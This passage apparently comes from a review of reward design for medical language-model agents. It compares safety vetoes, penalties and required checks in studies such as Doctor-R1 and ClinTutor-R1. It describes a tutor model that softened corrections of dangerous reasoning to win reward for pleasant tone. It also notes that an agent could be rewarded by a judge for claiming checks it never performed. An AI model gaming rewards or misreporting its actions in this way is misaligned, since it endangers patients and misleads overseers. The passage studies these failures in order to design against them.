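(quality of the answer, capped at 1 + β) − λ × (number of violations), with λ at least 1 + β

The cap meets Zhao's objection to finite penalties only for a single answer, where no amount of quality can make up for a violation. Training a policy maximises the average reward, so a veto in the reward still acts as a heavy weight on the probability of failure. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1.2, a way of answering that causes a violation 10 percent of the time loses 0.12 on average, and the model gains by adopting it if quality rises by more than that. The *HealthCraft* reward has the same property. An agent that raises its score on safe attempts from 0.7 to 0.9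 comes out ahead even if it now fails a critical criterion in 20 percent of attempts.

Geng and colleagues report that their method improved safety compliance by 21.7 percent on their own benchmark. The method also includes new grading criteria and a new model to apply them, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the veto.

*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule to train a model to interview patients. Each of the model's turns normally earns a weighted sum of eight scores, including empathy and accuracy, but an unsafe turn earns −1 whatever the other scores are. Removing the entire turn-by-turn reward lowered the model's average score on a medical benchmark from 36.3 to 32.6. This comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of the veto, because it removes the weighted scores as well.

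*ClinTutor-R1* (2025), which describes a model that tutors medical students, gives the clearest reason for a veto. During training, the model sometimes softened or skipped a correction when a student proposed something dangerous, because it was rewarded for a pleasant manner. So the designers added a large penalty for any failure to correct life-threatening reasoning, whatever the model's tone.

A veto also depends on the system that detects failures, often another language model. The detector that Geng and colleagues trained missed about 13 percent of safety violations. Dent checked one such judge against the simulator's log of actions, and in most of the disagreements the judge had credited the agent with steps it never took. An agent trained against that judge could earn reward for claiming to have checked something it had not. Where the log shows whether a criterion was met, it is a better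 basis for scoring than the judge.

### Requiring a check before the decision

The most serious failure in the refill task is renewing a drug without asking about the patient's kidneys. A designer could reduce the penalty for asking that question, penalise the agent for omitting it, or block renewal until the agent has asked. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) takes the second approach, subtracting 1.5 points when the agent misses a critical question and 2 when it settles on a diagnosis too early. Only the largest penalty in each group counts, so an agent that has already incurred it loses no more points for further failures in that group.

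None of these studies compares a required check with a reward weight. Murphy and Saenz list rewards for gathering sufficient evidence as future work, and Dent lists a comparison of strict and graded safety rules. The refill simulator would suit a test of a required check against a reward weight, because its best policy is known and an action mask could enforce the kidney question without retraining.

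The required question would carry a penalty of 0.03 for each patient the agent would otherwise not have asked. If renewing the drug for someone with failing kidneys lowered utility by 0.9, the question would offset its penalty if it prevented one such renewal in every 30 of those patients. But an agent that had learned to decide after one question might ask about the kidneys and renew the drug whatever the answer, so the rule would also have to block renewal when the answer indicates kidney failure.
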